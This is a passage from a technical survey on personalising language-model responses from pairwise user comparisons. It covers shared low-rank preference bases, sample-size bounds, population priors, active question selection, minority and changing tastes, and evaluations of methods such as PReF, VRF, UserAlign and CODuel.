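Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error proportional to √(r/m), the same scaling as in the matrix model. Their upper bound is larger by a factor of √r, and they leave closing the gap to future work.

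The table compares the squared bounds, omitting constants and logarithms. For shared LoRA, k is the width of the thin matrices, and a and b are the numbers of rows and columns in the matrix being adapted.

| Model | Falls with total comparisons | Falls only with comparisons per user | What replaces the number of items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference matrix | r·d2/n | r/m | – |
| Shared basis, personal weights | r²·f/n | r²/m | Features f |
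| Shared LoRA | k·a/n | k·b/m | Rows a |
| Recorded context | r·(c + f)/n | None | Features f and facts c |

Replacing d2 with f in the earlier formula for comparisons per user gives r·(1 + f/d1). The next table compares its values for r = 5 and f = 4,096 features with the figures for fixed lists, again leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Users | 1,000 fixed responses | A million fixed responses | 4,096 features, any responses |
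|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55 | 50,005 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,005 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 5.5 | 505 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 5.05 | 55 | 5.2 |

The last column comes from counting parameters, and the theorem of Park and colleagues would multiply it by another factor of r. With 100 users, using features requires more comparisons from each user than using a list of 1,000 responses, because the model must learn 4,096 numbers for each basis function instead of 1,000. But with features, the requirement doesn't grow with the number of responses the assistant writes.

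Like the figures for the matrix, these figures can't be used as absolute counts. The theorem's main constant is unspecified, and its definitions imply a factor of about 6,400 in the first term even when no utility exceeds 1. This factor grows exponentially with the range of utilities.

The bound also has a multiplier that depends on which responses users compared. If they voted on drafts from an old assistant and the best new assistant would write quite differently, the votes provide little information about the new responses and the bound becomes weak. For a fixed list, the sampling graph has a similar effect.

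The bound for shared LoRA has two extra terms that more votes do not reduce. One measures how far users' true parameters, taken together, depart from the shared dimensions, and the other measures this departure for the individual user. The terms appear because the bound does not assume that an exact shared basis exists, and they vanish if one does. The square root in Liu and colleagues' theorem implies that the comparisons needed for an error of ε grow as 1/ε², as in the matrix bound, although their summary states 1/ε.

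A model that uses recorded context has no personal weights to learn, so there is no personal term. A thousand users could each give a handful of votes, or a few users could give thousands, provided that their recorded facts vary enough. The model can also treat each user's identity as the only recorded fact. The matrix then has one row per user, c equals d1, and r·(c + f)/n becomes r·(1 + f/d1)/m, which is the same scaling as for learned weights.

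### Many raters or many votes each

Barreto and colleagues take another approach to sample size. They ask how well a model's average loss on the training votes predicts its loss across the whole population, including people who never voted. For a single fixed model with many raters, the difference is at most about

√( 2g · (Vwithin/m + Vbetween) / d1 ),

where g depends only on the chosen confidence level. Vwithin measures how much the loss varies from vote to vote for one rater, and Vbetween how much raters' average losses differ. More votes from the same raters shrink only the first part. With a fixed number of raters, some error remains however many votes each gives.

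For a fixed number of votes, the bound is therefore smallest when each vote comes from a different rater. If the two variances are equal, the bound with 10,000 votes from 1,000 raters is about 2.3 times as large as with single votes from 10,000 raters.

That advice suits measuring a model's loss better than training a personalised one. If every rater votes once, the data show how often the pooled population picks each response, but not whether the people who like short answers about cooking also like short answers about tax. A shared basis consists of such connections. Learning them takes at least two votes from the same person, and locating that person along r dimensions takes more. Barreto and colleagues partly recognise this in their theory, where each rater supplies a separate set of votes for fitting the weights. In practice, it makes sense to recruit widely once each rater gives enough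 votes to reveal a pattern.

### Why users' tastes must differ

Learning a shared basis also requires users whose preferences differ. Suppose everyone puts a weight of 1 on both length and warmth. Response B (long and cool) and response C (short and warm) then have a utility of zero for everyone, and users choose between them at random. A model in which B and C are identical, each scoring zero on both basis functions, fits the votes perfectly.

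The mistake doesn't affect predictions for these users, who care only about the sum of the two scores. It does affect predictions for a newcomer who cares only about length and would pick B over C 88% of the time. The model represents B and C identically, so it predicts 50% whatever weights it gives the newcomer. If half the original users had weights of (1, −1), the model would have learned from their votes to distinguish B from C.

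Park and colleagues rule out the first situation by assuming that users' weights vary substantially in all r dimensions. When each user has a single list of weights, the r-th squared singular value of the weight matrix must therefore grow in proportion to the number of users. Liu and colleagues also need the corresponding quantity to be large, but they interpret a large value as a sign that users are similar. That interpretation is misleading for single lists of weights, because the quantity would be zero if all users were identical and r were at least 2.

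*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) sets out a weaker condition. Users' weights need to span only the reward directions that can change which response is best for at least one user. For example, if a third basis function for spelling style moved utilities by 0.01 and never changed the best response, it would not matter that every user gave it the same weight.

The condition holds if users' weights span all r dimensions. To check this, one multiplies each weight in a user's list by every weight in the same list to form an r × r table, averages the tables over users, and tests whether the average is invertible. If everyone has weights of (1, 1), all four entries of the average table are 1 and it has no inverse. For Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, the diagonal entries are 1 and 1.25 and the others are zero, so the average table is invertible.

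Under this condition, Kang proves that the total loss stays bounded, however long the learner runs, for a simple learner that refits the model after every vote and favours responses with high predicted utility. The loss in each round is the difference in utility between the user's best response and the one the model ranks first. With a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed for an expected loss of ε grows only as log(1/ε). Each tenfold reduction in the loss therefore requires the same number of extra comparisons, whereas under a 1/√m bound it would require 100 times as many comparisons in total. According to Kang's theorem, without the condition, the total loss of every learner in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

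### The assumptions behind the fast rates

These rates depend on strong assumptions. The set of users is finite, and the same users keep returning. The true rewards belong to the class of models that the learner considers. For every user and prompt, the best response beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. The expected loss can shrink so quickly because, once the estimates are accurate to within half that margin, the model picks the best response and the loss is zero.

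A margin is plausible for a short list of distinct items but much less so for open-ended text, where changing one word of the best response usually gives another that is almost as good. Kang defends assuming a margin as a convention that ignores differences too small for people to notice.

The margin also appears to undermine the claim that diversity is necessary. A lack of diversity can cause lasting losses among existing users only if two possible sets of rewards predict nearly the same votes but have different best responses. Yet if the best response leads by a fixed margin under both sets, and their scores differ by less than half that margin, the best response must be the same. The assumptions thus seem to rule out such a pair. Kang's theorem for fixed datasets is consistent with this reading, since it reaches the log(1/ε) rate without assuming diversity. The case for diversity is strongest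 for newcomers, whose weights may point in directions that earlier users' votes gave no information about.

Kang's simulation runs the online test on only one population, which satisfies the condition, so it does not settle the matter. Ten simulated users with ten basis functions gave 400,000 votes in total, and the cumulative loss levelled off within the first 200,000, or up to 20,000 votes per user. The theorem's constants depend on the margin and the complexity of the model class, and do not show how few votes would have been enough.

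## Learning a new user's preferences

Once a service has learned a shared basis from earlier users, it can compute the basis scores of any response, so it only has to estimate a new user's r weights. It does this by logistic regression on that user's votes. The regression is convex, so it avoids the unstable training that Shenfeld and colleagues encountered when they fitted weights and basis functions together.

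### The precision of one weight

Take a single basis function, such as length. Let w be the new user's weight on it, and let x be the difference between two responses' length scores. The user picks the first response with probability p = σ(wx), and the second derivative of one vote's log-likelihood with respect to w is −p(1 − p)·x². The size of this curvature is the vote's Fisher information, which measures how well the vote separates nearby values of w. Information adds up across votes, and p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, so m votes provide at most mv/4, where v is the mean of x². With enough votes, the standard error of the estimated weight is one over the square root of the information. It is therefore at least about

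2 / √(mv).

Fradkin and colleagues estimate from Arena votes that users' weights on length have a standard deviation of 0.30 around the population average. They measure length in standard deviations (on a log scale), so two unrelated responses have a mean squared difference of v = 2. After 10 comparisons, the standard error of a user's estimated weight is at least 0.45, more than the 0.30 by which users typically differ from the average. The average is therefore still a better guess than an estimate from the user's votes alone. The two are equally good after about m = 22 comparisons, when 2/√(2m) = 0.30.

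Real votes will usually be less informative than this. If the two responses typically differ by 1 in total utility, p(1 − p) is about 0.2 and the break-even point rises to 28 comparisons. If they differ by 2, it rises to 53. Correlated features also make the estimates less precise. If response length and the number of lists have a correlation of 0.7, separating a user's taste for length from their taste for lists takes about twice as many votes.

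The same votes provide information about all r weights, but the errors in the weights add up when the model predicts a choice. With unrelated features and a nearly indifferent user, each weight contributes 4/m to the variance of a predicted utility difference, so the typical mistake is about

2 · √(r/m).

This formula has the same √(r/m) scaling as the earlier bounds, but its constant is small enough to be useful in practice. For r = 5, the typical error is 1 after 20 comparisons and 0.5 after 80. The formula is a large-sample approximation and underestimates the error when the number of comparisons, m, is close to the rank, r.

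### Starting from the population average

Five weights can almost always reproduce all five of a user's votes, and the likelihood then has no maximum, as with Dev's single vote. Ten votes are not much safer, because five weights can reproduce ten random votes half the time.

A population prior prevents this by making large departures from the average costly. Fradkin and colleagues choose the deviations dk that maximise

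log-likelihood of the votes − ½ · (sum of dk²/sk² over all tastes k),

where sk is the standard deviation of taste k across users. A taste that hardly varies between people therefore needs strong evidence before the estimate moves.

The average estimated weight on length is 0.39, so most people prefer longer responses. Suppose a new user picks the shorter of two responses whose lengths differ by 1.4 standard deviations. Without a prior, the estimate of their weight would go to minus infinity. With the prior, it falls from 0.39 to 0.31. After ten such choices in total, it falls to −0.17, and the model predicts a 56% chance that they will choose the shorter response again. The model adapts slowly to users who dislike long responses, but only about 9% of users do.

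The table shows the typical error in the weight on length, with and without the prior, when votes are as informative as possible.

| Comparisons | Votes alone | Votes and prior | Share of the prior variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.29 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 18% |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 22 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 50% |
| 40 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 82% |

The centre of the prior matters as well as its width. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise the squared weights of new users, which amounts to a prior centred on zero. Before the first vote, the model therefore predicts that a new user is indifferent between all responses, which discards whatever the population agrees on.

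A user can also help set the prior. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model propose about ten named dimensions for a type of choice, such as emotional depth for films. After each choice, the system shows in words what it would infer about the person's tastes, and the person can confirm, remove or change each inference. The average of these edits becomes the centre of the prior. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of further choices, and the edits could improve them again. An edit takes more effort than a vote, but it lets the person specify which difference between the two options mattered.

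### Forty comparisons in simulation

Fradkin and colleagues simulated how quickly a service could learn people's tastes in this way. They drew 200 users from their estimated distribution. In each of 40 rounds, a user submitted a new prompt and saw two responses, one from the language model that currently looked best for that user and one from another model picked at random. The user chose one or rejected both, and the service updated its estimates of 16 tastes and of the user's concern for accuracy. For each of 800 other prompts, the service then picked the response with the highest predicted utility from ten models' answers.

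After 10 comparisons, the service had closed 29% of the gap in utility between serving the average user's favourite response and choosing responses with exact knowledge of the user's tastes. After 40, it had closed 58%. Against a policy of always serving Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model in the sample, the service won 53% of the time before any feedback and 60% after 40 comparisons. With exact knowledge of users' tastes, it would have won 65% of the time. If the win rate rises linearly with utility, it would be about 56% after 10 comparisons.

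The shares of the gap closed are close to the 31% and 64% in the table, although they measure utility across many tastes and the table describes uncertainty about a single taste. The share after 40 choices also hardly depends on how the service uses what it has learned. When the service learned from random pairs and had to assign each user one model for all prompts, it gained about three-fifths as much as with known tastes. When it described the user's tastes to Gemini in a written instruction, it gained 63% as much as with known tastes.

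How much it helps to know a user's tastes depends on how the service uses them. Assigning each user one model won only 51% of the time after the user had made 10 choices, 53% after 40, and 55% when the user's tastes were known. Picking among ten finished responses works better, but the service has to generate all ten.

The simulation makes learning easier in two ways. The simulated users are drawn from the service's prior, so the prior is exactly right. Their tastes also never change, whereas lasting differences between people can't be distinguished in the Arena data from changes in one person's tastes between votes. If only half the variance in the taste for length is lasting, the break-even point doubles to 44 comparisons, and the other half can't be predicted from a user's past votes, however many there are.

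### Choosing the questions

Choosing pairs at random wastes many questions. Users vary a lot in their taste for links (standard deviation 1.5), but only 4% of the Arena responses contain one. Two random responses therefore seldom differ in whether they have links, so v is about 0.08 and the break-even point is again more than 20 comparisons. If every question compared a response with links to one without, v would be 1 and two or three comparisons would be enough.

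PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, makes this choice automatically. It puts the information from a user's votes about their r weights into an r × r table. From this table, it finds the combination of weights that the votes give least information about, then generates two responses that differ mainly along that combination. If Ana has only compared A with C, which differ in length but not in warmth, her next question would be A against B, which differ in warmth but not in length. With simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way gave the same accuracy as more than 40 random ones. A model trained on one user's votes alone needed over 500.

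Those simulated users were easy to learn about. A language model played each user, who had two strong traits from a list of 14, such as a liking for concise or humorous replies. Strong tastes can be learned from few comparisons. A taste with a standard deviation of 1 and v = 2 reaches its break-even point after two comparisons, compared with 22 for the taste for length on Arena.

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF on volunteers, all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. (The main text reports 28 volunteers and the appendix 25.) PReF learned each volunteer's weights from 15 choices. Each volunteer then made 15 more choices, between a standard GPT-4o reply and a personalised revision of it. Volunteers chose the personalised reply 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Some preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent.

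This shows that 15 votes can lead to replies that people prefer, but not that personalisation was the reason. PReF picked each personalised reply from a large pool of revisions, and a reply picked for the average volunteer might also have beaten GPT-4o's first attempt. Giving some volunteers replies chosen with another volunteer's weights would have shown whether personalisation made the difference. The study also did not compare chosen questions with random ones.

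Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) did make that comparison with people in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*. Their method, UserAlign, searches a fixed pool for the best response to one prompt, without trying to learn every weight accurately. Each question pairs the response that currently looks best with the one that could beat it by the widest margin under some set of weights still consistent with the votes. UserAlign stops asking questions when no other response could win by more than a tolerance ε.

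Their theorem says that, with probability 1 − δ, the number of questions is at most a constant times Ω·K²·log(Ω·K²), where

Ω = S² · κ · (d + log(1/δ)) / g².

Here K is the number of responses in the pool, d is the number of features, and S is a limit on the size of the user's weights. g is the larger of ε and the smallest utility gap in the pool. κ is the inverse of the smallest vote variance, so κ is at least 4. For 20 responses, 64 features, S = 3, δ = 0.05 and g = 0.5, the bound is about 59 million questions, even with the unstated constant set to one. In the experiments, a version of UserAlign that follows the theory usually reached the 199-question limit without making a decision.

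The practical version assumes that every answer is free of error. Each answer rules out all the weights that would have predicted the opposite choice, so the set of possible weights shrinks quickly. With simulated users asking for food suggestions, the method stopped after 19 questions on average, and the response it chose beat the standard response 99% of the time. A model fitted to 20 random comparisons won 90% of the time, and one fitted to 199 won only 93%. The number of questions did not grow with the square of the pool's size. With 1,000 responses in the pool, ten questions gave a win rate of 91%.

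Pădurean and colleagues then recruited 960 people online. Some played an assigned character and others followed their own preferences. The table shows how often the final choice beat the standard response, after 10 questions for food and 20 for images.

| Task | Random response | Random questions | Chosen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, assigned character | 44% | 78% | 89% |
| Food, own preferences | 44% | 77% | 86% |
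| Images, assigned character | 47% | 82% | 90% |
| Images, own preferences | 42% | 79% | 82% |

Chosen questions did better in every row, but the advantage was smaller when people followed their own preferences. Each difference between the last two columns has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 3-point gain for images could easily be due to chance.

The assumption that users answer without error is also least safe when they are judging by their own preferences. If the two responses in every question differ in utility by 2, a user has only a 28% chance of giving ten answers that all agree with their utilities. A single wrong answer permanently rules out the user's true weights. UserAlign can still find a good response, because many sets of weights favour the same response, but the remaining weights are a poor basis for later predictions. UserAlign makes no such predictions, since it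 starts afresh with each prompt. Ten questions are a lot to answer for one dinner suggestion, whereas PReF can apply what it learns from 15 questions to every later request.

### Keeping the uncertainty

PReF and LoRe each produce a single best estimate of a user's weights, which doesn't show whether it is based on two comparisons or two hundred. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* proposes *variational reward factorisation* (VRF), which keeps a distribution over the weights instead. A neural network turns each of the user's comparisons into a Gaussian, whose mean represents what the comparison suggests about the user and whose variance represents how unclear it is. VRF then multiplies the Gaussians, which weights each mean by the inverse of its variance. For example, combining a comparison with mean 1 and variance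 1 with a vaguer one with mean 0 and variance 4 gives a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.8.

Each shared basis function has its own Gaussian, and the model gives more weight to the functions whose Gaussians are closest to the user's distribution. During training, a penalty keeps users' distributions near the basis Gaussians, which together act as a population prior with several peaks.

VRF also makes less confident predictions when the basis functions differ. Suppose a user puts equal weight on two of them, and one scores a response 3 points above the alternative while the other scores it 1 point below. The average difference is 1 and the variance is 4. VRF divides the average by √(1 + 4π/8), or 1.6, and predicts a 65% chance that the user will choose the response, rather than 73%.

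Both measures of uncertainty have shortcomings for a service. Two comparisons that contradict each other reduce the user's variance just as much as two that agree, unless the network rates each one as unclear on its own. Someone known for certain to value two qualities equally gets the same toned-down predictions as someone about whom little is known.

The accuracy figures for new users are still good evidence for using a prior. On PersonalLLM, a dataset of simulated users with very diverse tastes, each new user supplied nine comparisons. VRF predicted 95.1% of their further choices. A pooled model that ignored individual differences predicted 90.5%, more than LoRe (88.6%) or PReF (81.1%). PReF had reached 94.4% for the users whose votes trained its basis, so most of its loss came from estimating new users' weights, and a poor estimate can make predictions less accurate than not personalising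 at all.

On PRISM, with votes from real people, the gain was much smaller. VRF predicted 61.6% of new users' choices, against 60.2% for the pooled model. Its lead over the best competing method was largest, at 1.9 percentage points, when users had supplied only one comparison, which is when a prior should help most. Replacing the fitted prior with a standard Gaussian cut VRF's accuracy to 60.3%, no better than the pooled model. VRF's predicted probabilities were also more reliable, with an average gap between predicted and actual choice rates of 2.7 percentage points, against 8.4 for the pooled model.

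### Learning the prior from earlier sessions

A new service has no earlier users to learn a prior from. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) studies this case with TutorDuel, a benchmark in which students arrive one at a time, ask a tutor 24 questions each and never return. For each question, the service shows answers in two of six teaching styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples, and the student picks one.

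The benchmark measures regret while a method learns a student's preferences. For each pair of answers shown, regret is the sum of the two answers' shortfalls in utility from the student's best answer. If the three best answers have utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, showing the second and third gives a regret of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. Showing the best two would still give the minimum regret of 0.2, so the excess regret is 0.5. A method's score is the percentage by which it reduces excess regret compared with showing random pairs.

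Their method, CODuel, gives each student seven weights, one for each style and one for a language model's judgment of how well a style suits the question. After every session, it refits a mixture of Gaussians to the weights of all earlier students and uses it as the next student's prior. Part of the prior always stays broad, in case the new student is unlike any earlier one. After n sessions, this part has a weight of at least 20/(20 + n), which is 50% after 20 sessions and 10% after 180. CODuel will also show a pair that looks slightly worse if the student's choice would reveal what kind of student this is, because better answers to the remaining questions can make up for the loss.

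Puech and colleagues tested it on three groups of 350 simulated students. The students in one group were based on eight written profiles. Each student in the other two groups had their own combination of traits, and those in the last group also had quirks.

| Method | Eight profiles | Trait combinations | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same two styles for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| Each student learned separately | 30 | 27 | 28 |
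| Learned population mean (HierTS) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed weights per student, with hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

Learning from earlier students raised the score from 27–30 to 44–48. The benefit grew as sessions accumulated, with CODuel's excess regret about 15% below that of separate learning for the first quarter of students and 27% to 31% below for the last quarter.

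HierTS, which learns the population's average weights but takes their spread as given, did worse than separate learning on the eight profiles. Those students had little in common, as the score of 5 for a fixed pair of styles shows, so the average described hardly any of them. A version of CODuel whose prior had a single narrow peak had 9% to 30% more excess regret than the full method. On the students used for development, one Gaussian with a fitted spread worked as well as the mixture. So it seems more important for a prior to capture how widely people vary than to sort them into types. That may also explain VRF's result, since the standard Gaussian that replaced its prior had not been fitted to the population.

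These scores are better evidence about the algorithms than about students, because a language model played every student and judged every pair of answers. The model agreed with two of the researchers on 74% and 73% of 204 comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other on 70%, so it was a reasonable stand-in for their guesses about the described students. But the shared structure was built into the data, because about 44 students shared each of the eight profiles and the other groups recombined a short list of traits.

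Puech and colleagues therefore also tested what happens without shared structure. In one control, they shuffled the teaching-style labels separately for each student, so that one student's liking for proofs corresponded to another's liking for analogies. In the other, a numerical simulation, they drew users' weights with no common pattern. In both controls, CODuel's excess regret stayed within 1% of separate learning.

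A safeguard accounts for this in the numerical simulation. CODuel predicts each choice in advance, once with the learned prior and once without it. It uses the prior to select answers only after at least eight sessions, and only while predictions made with the prior have been better on average for earlier students. Without this safeguard, excess regret in the simulation was 13% higher than with separate learning. With the shuffled labels, removing the safeguard made no clear difference. Because the safeguard averages over all earlier students, CODuel can keep using the prior when it helps most students but harms a few.

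## Users who do not fit the shared structure

A low-rank model with a small average error can still serve some users badly, especially those whose tastes are rare or change with the task or over time.

### When preferences are only roughly low-rank

Real preferences probably combine a few strong patterns with many weak ones. Let sj be the strength of the j-th pattern, meaning its contribution to a typical utility. (It is the pattern's singular value, weighted by the sampling graph and divided by √d1.) The theorem of Negahban and colleagues then becomes

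E² ≤ 36 · A · τ · ( √(2r) · E + sum of sj over all j > r ),

where τ = λ√d1. With at least as many users as items, τ is proportional to √(log(d1 + d2)/m), so it shrinks as each user gives more comparisons.

The first term in the brackets is the estimation error, which comes from learning r patterns from noisy votes, and it rises with r. The second is the approximation error, which comes from the patterns that a rank-r matrix leaves out, and it falls with r. Without the constants, E² is roughly r·τ² plus τ times the total strength of the omitted patterns. The table shows the trade-off when τ is 0.2 and the strengths start at 1 and halve each time.

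| r | Estimation | Approximation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.025 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.213 |

The bound holds for every number of patterns r at once, so the smallest total over r applies. Including one more pattern adds τ² to the estimation part and subtracts τ times the pattern's strength from the approximation part, so it lowers the total only if the pattern is stronger than τ. Four times as many comparisons would halve τ and make the fourth pattern worth including.

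The same reasoning gives a bound for approximately low-rank matrices. For q between 0 and 1, let Rq be the sum of sj^q over all patterns. At q = 0 this counts the patterns, and for larger q it stays small if the strengths fall quickly. At most Rq/τ^q patterns can be stronger than τ, and the strengths of the others add up to at most Rq·τ^(1−q). Each part of E² is therefore at most Rq·τ^(2−q). Taking the square root and restoring A gives the corollary that Negahban and colleagues prove, written here in terms of strengths:

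E ≤ c · √Rq · ( A · √(log(d1 + d2)/m) )^((2−q)/2).

The exponent is 1 for an exactly low-rank matrix and 0.75 for q = 0.5, which suits strengths that fall faster than 1/j². With q = 0.5, halving the error takes 6.3 times as many comparisons instead of 4, and cutting it to a tenth takes 464 times as many instead of 100. If 76 comparisons per user still give an error of 1, an error of 0.1 takes about 35,300 per user instead of the 7,600 given earlier. The lower bound of Negahban and colleagues assumes an exact rank, so it does not rule out a faster rate here.

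### How a minority taste disappears

Suppose that g of the d1 users share a taste that nobody else has, and that it contributes a to their typical utility. If it is unrelated to the other patterns, it adds a singular value of about a√g to the matrix that the estimator penalises. Setting that singular value to s instead raises the loss by about (ψ/d1)·(s − a√g)², where ψ is the variance of a typical vote, and the penalty adds λs. The total is smallest at

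s = a√g − d1·λ/(2ψ),

or at zero if this is negative. Shrinkage therefore removes the taste completely unless a√g exceeds a threshold proportional to d1·λ.

With at least as many users as items, λ is proportional to √(log(d1 + d2)/(m·d1)). Substituting this and squaring both sides gives the condition for the taste to survive:

g/d1 > C · log(d1 + d2) / (m·a²).

The table shows the smallest group that survives for 1,000 items, with C and a both set to 1.

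| Users | Comparisons per user | Smallest share | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76 | 10% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 76 | 12% | 1,220 |
| 1,000 | 380 | 2% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 380 | 2.4% | 245 |

Recruiting ten times as many users does not help, because the chance patterns that the penalty has to suppress grow as fast as the group. More comparisons per user do help, but a weaker taste needs many more of them, since halving its strength a quadruples the share of users required. A group near the minimum size keeps only part of the strength of its taste, and even a group four times that size keeps only half.

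This calculation is heuristic because it treats the loss as quadratic and accounts for noise only through λ. C also depends on how the analyst sets λ. With the λ from the proof, C is at least 512, and even a taste that all 1,000 users shared would need about 3,900 comparisons per user to survive the penalty. The result applies only to this penalty. With enough users, a method that used correlations between each person's votes could in principle detect a rare taste from two votes per person, but it could not reliably identify who held it.

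### Average error and the worst-served users

Suppose 98% of users give long responses a utility of 1 and short ones −1, and the other 2% have the opposite taste. A model that assigns everyone the majority's utilities has a root-mean-square error of √(0.02 × 2²), or 0.28, across all users. For the minority the error is 2, which is worse than the error of 1 from assuming they are indifferent to length. When two responses differ in length, this model predicts 86.6% of all users' choices correctly, compared with 88.1% for a model with the correct utilities for every user. The averages differ by only 1.5 points, but the first model predicts just 12% of the minority's choices correctly, compared with 88% for the second.

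A negative weight on length is enough to describe this minority. Eldagla and colleagues tested signed weights with 60 simulated users who often disagreed. With one basis function, their model predicted 89.0% of held-out choices, while LoRe, which uses non-negative weights, predicted 50.9%. With two basis functions, LoRe predicted 88.8%.

A population prior makes the model slow to adapt to this minority, as it does for the Arena users who dislike long responses. Weights on length here have a mean of 0.96 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Under a normal prior with these values, a minority user must make about 32 random comparisons before the estimated weight is expected to turn negative.

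Experiments with simulated users show large gaps of this kind. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gave each user 20 training comparisons. In its version of PersonalLLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences other users shared least. In DSP, each user preferred one of five writing styles, and three of the styles had only 5% of users each. The study compared a pooled reward model with three personalised ones: VPL, which infers a hidden profile from a user's comparisons; GPO, which learns to predict preferences from a few examples; and P-RLHF, which learns a vector for each user.

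| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |

VPL and GPO did no better for the PersonalLLM minority than the pooled model, so a model given information about the user can still learn mainly the majority's preferences. However, the populations were extreme. Nearly every PersonalLLM user followed just one of ten existing reward models, so the users were close to ten discrete types with perfectly consistent choices.

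Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, found a similar pattern among eight simulated users, one of whom agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. A separate model preserved this user's preferences, a personalised model trained on everyone's votes preserved them only partly, and a pooled model did not preserve them.

Results on real votes are less alarming. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts PRISM users into groups with between 18 and 930 votes each. Its accuracy was 65.3% averaged over votes and 65.2% averaged over groups, so small groups did not do noticeably worse overall. But small groups may not have unusual tastes, and an average over groups can hide a group with low accuracy.

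### Tastes that depend on the task

A basis function takes the prompt as input, so it can represent a change in preference that all users share, such as wanting shorter answers about cooking than about tax. But if the change differs between users, as when Ana wants brevity only for cooking and Ben only for tax, each user needs a separate weight on length for each subject. Two tastes that vary independently across five kinds of task can take up ten dimensions instead of two, which multiplies the comparisons each user must give by five.

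In *CUPID*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) built 756 simulated histories with such conflicts. In one, a researcher wants to emphasise classical methods when writing with one colleague and computational methods with another. The team asked ten language models, all from early 2025 or before, to infer which preference applied to a new request. No model got more than half of its inferred requirements right, and none found more than 65% of the true ones.

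Newer models still often fail to apply a preference selectively, even when they are given it. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a stored preference and two situations, only one of which called for using it. When the models wrote their own replies, which another language model graded, both replies were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of pairs, and the model used the preference both times in 71% to 92%. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for the self-serve urn, but Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn and visiting another shop later. More comparisons about coffee would not fix this mistake, because the model already had the user's preference.

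One response, proposed in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), is to keep two vectors for each user, one for lasting tastes and one for the current session. This prevents a temporary need from overwriting a lasting taste, but the system has to learn a new session vector from a few messages each time. The method has not yet been tried with real users.

### Tastes that change over time

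Users can change their answers because their tastes have changed or because of random error. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Random error could explain this, since under the MNL model a user with a fixed utility difference of 2 between the options departs from their usual answer 12% of the time. Models fitted to each session separately give better evidence of change, because their predictions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random.

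Over short periods, noise may affect ratings of chatbot responses more than genuine changes of preference do. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines 44 cases in which a PRISM participant gave the same response different scores, and classifies only one as a genuine change of preference. In 57% of the cases, the content gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference.

Over months, people's aims change too. *DRACULA* (2026) had 18 people choose the steps an AI research assistant should take, then choose again for the same requests five months later. Their new choices predicted their old ones with a score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. One user first wanted an introductory definition for an audience, but dropped it later when reading the report alone. Preferences can also change soon after a user rates a response. In *Stayin' Aligned Over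 Time* (2026), a study of everyday use, participants often revised their ratings after acting on a response.

Discounting old votes lets a model follow such changes but limits its precision. Suppose a user's weight on length drifts randomly, typically by 0.1 over ten comparisons. Even with the best discounting, the standard error from votes alone levels off at about 0.21, the same as from 45 comparisons when tastes are fixed. After that, further votes keep the estimate up to date but don't make it more precise.

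Old data can still be useful. *WASP* (2026) tests how much better a language model predicts a person's later writing when given their earlier writing instead of somebody else's. The oldest texts gave 48% of the benefit of the most recent ones in one dataset and 7% in the other. Each service therefore has to measure how fast to discount old data.

### Groups with separate bases

Groups of users may judge responses by entirely different qualities. If there are five equally large groups, each with three dimensions of its own, a single low-rank model needs 15 dimensions and must estimate 15 weights for every user, although 12 of them are zero. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons per user is r·(1 + d2/d1), where r is the number of dimensions, d1 the number of users and d2 the number of items. With 10,000 users and 1,000 items, this gives 16.5 for the joint model and 4.5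 for separate models, each with 2,000 users.

The saving is 12 comparisons per user regardless of the number of users, because both approaches must learn the same number of item scores. But separate models require knowing which group each user belongs to. If every user is a group of one, pooling does not help, as the TutorDuel control with shuffled labels showed.

### What the remedies cost

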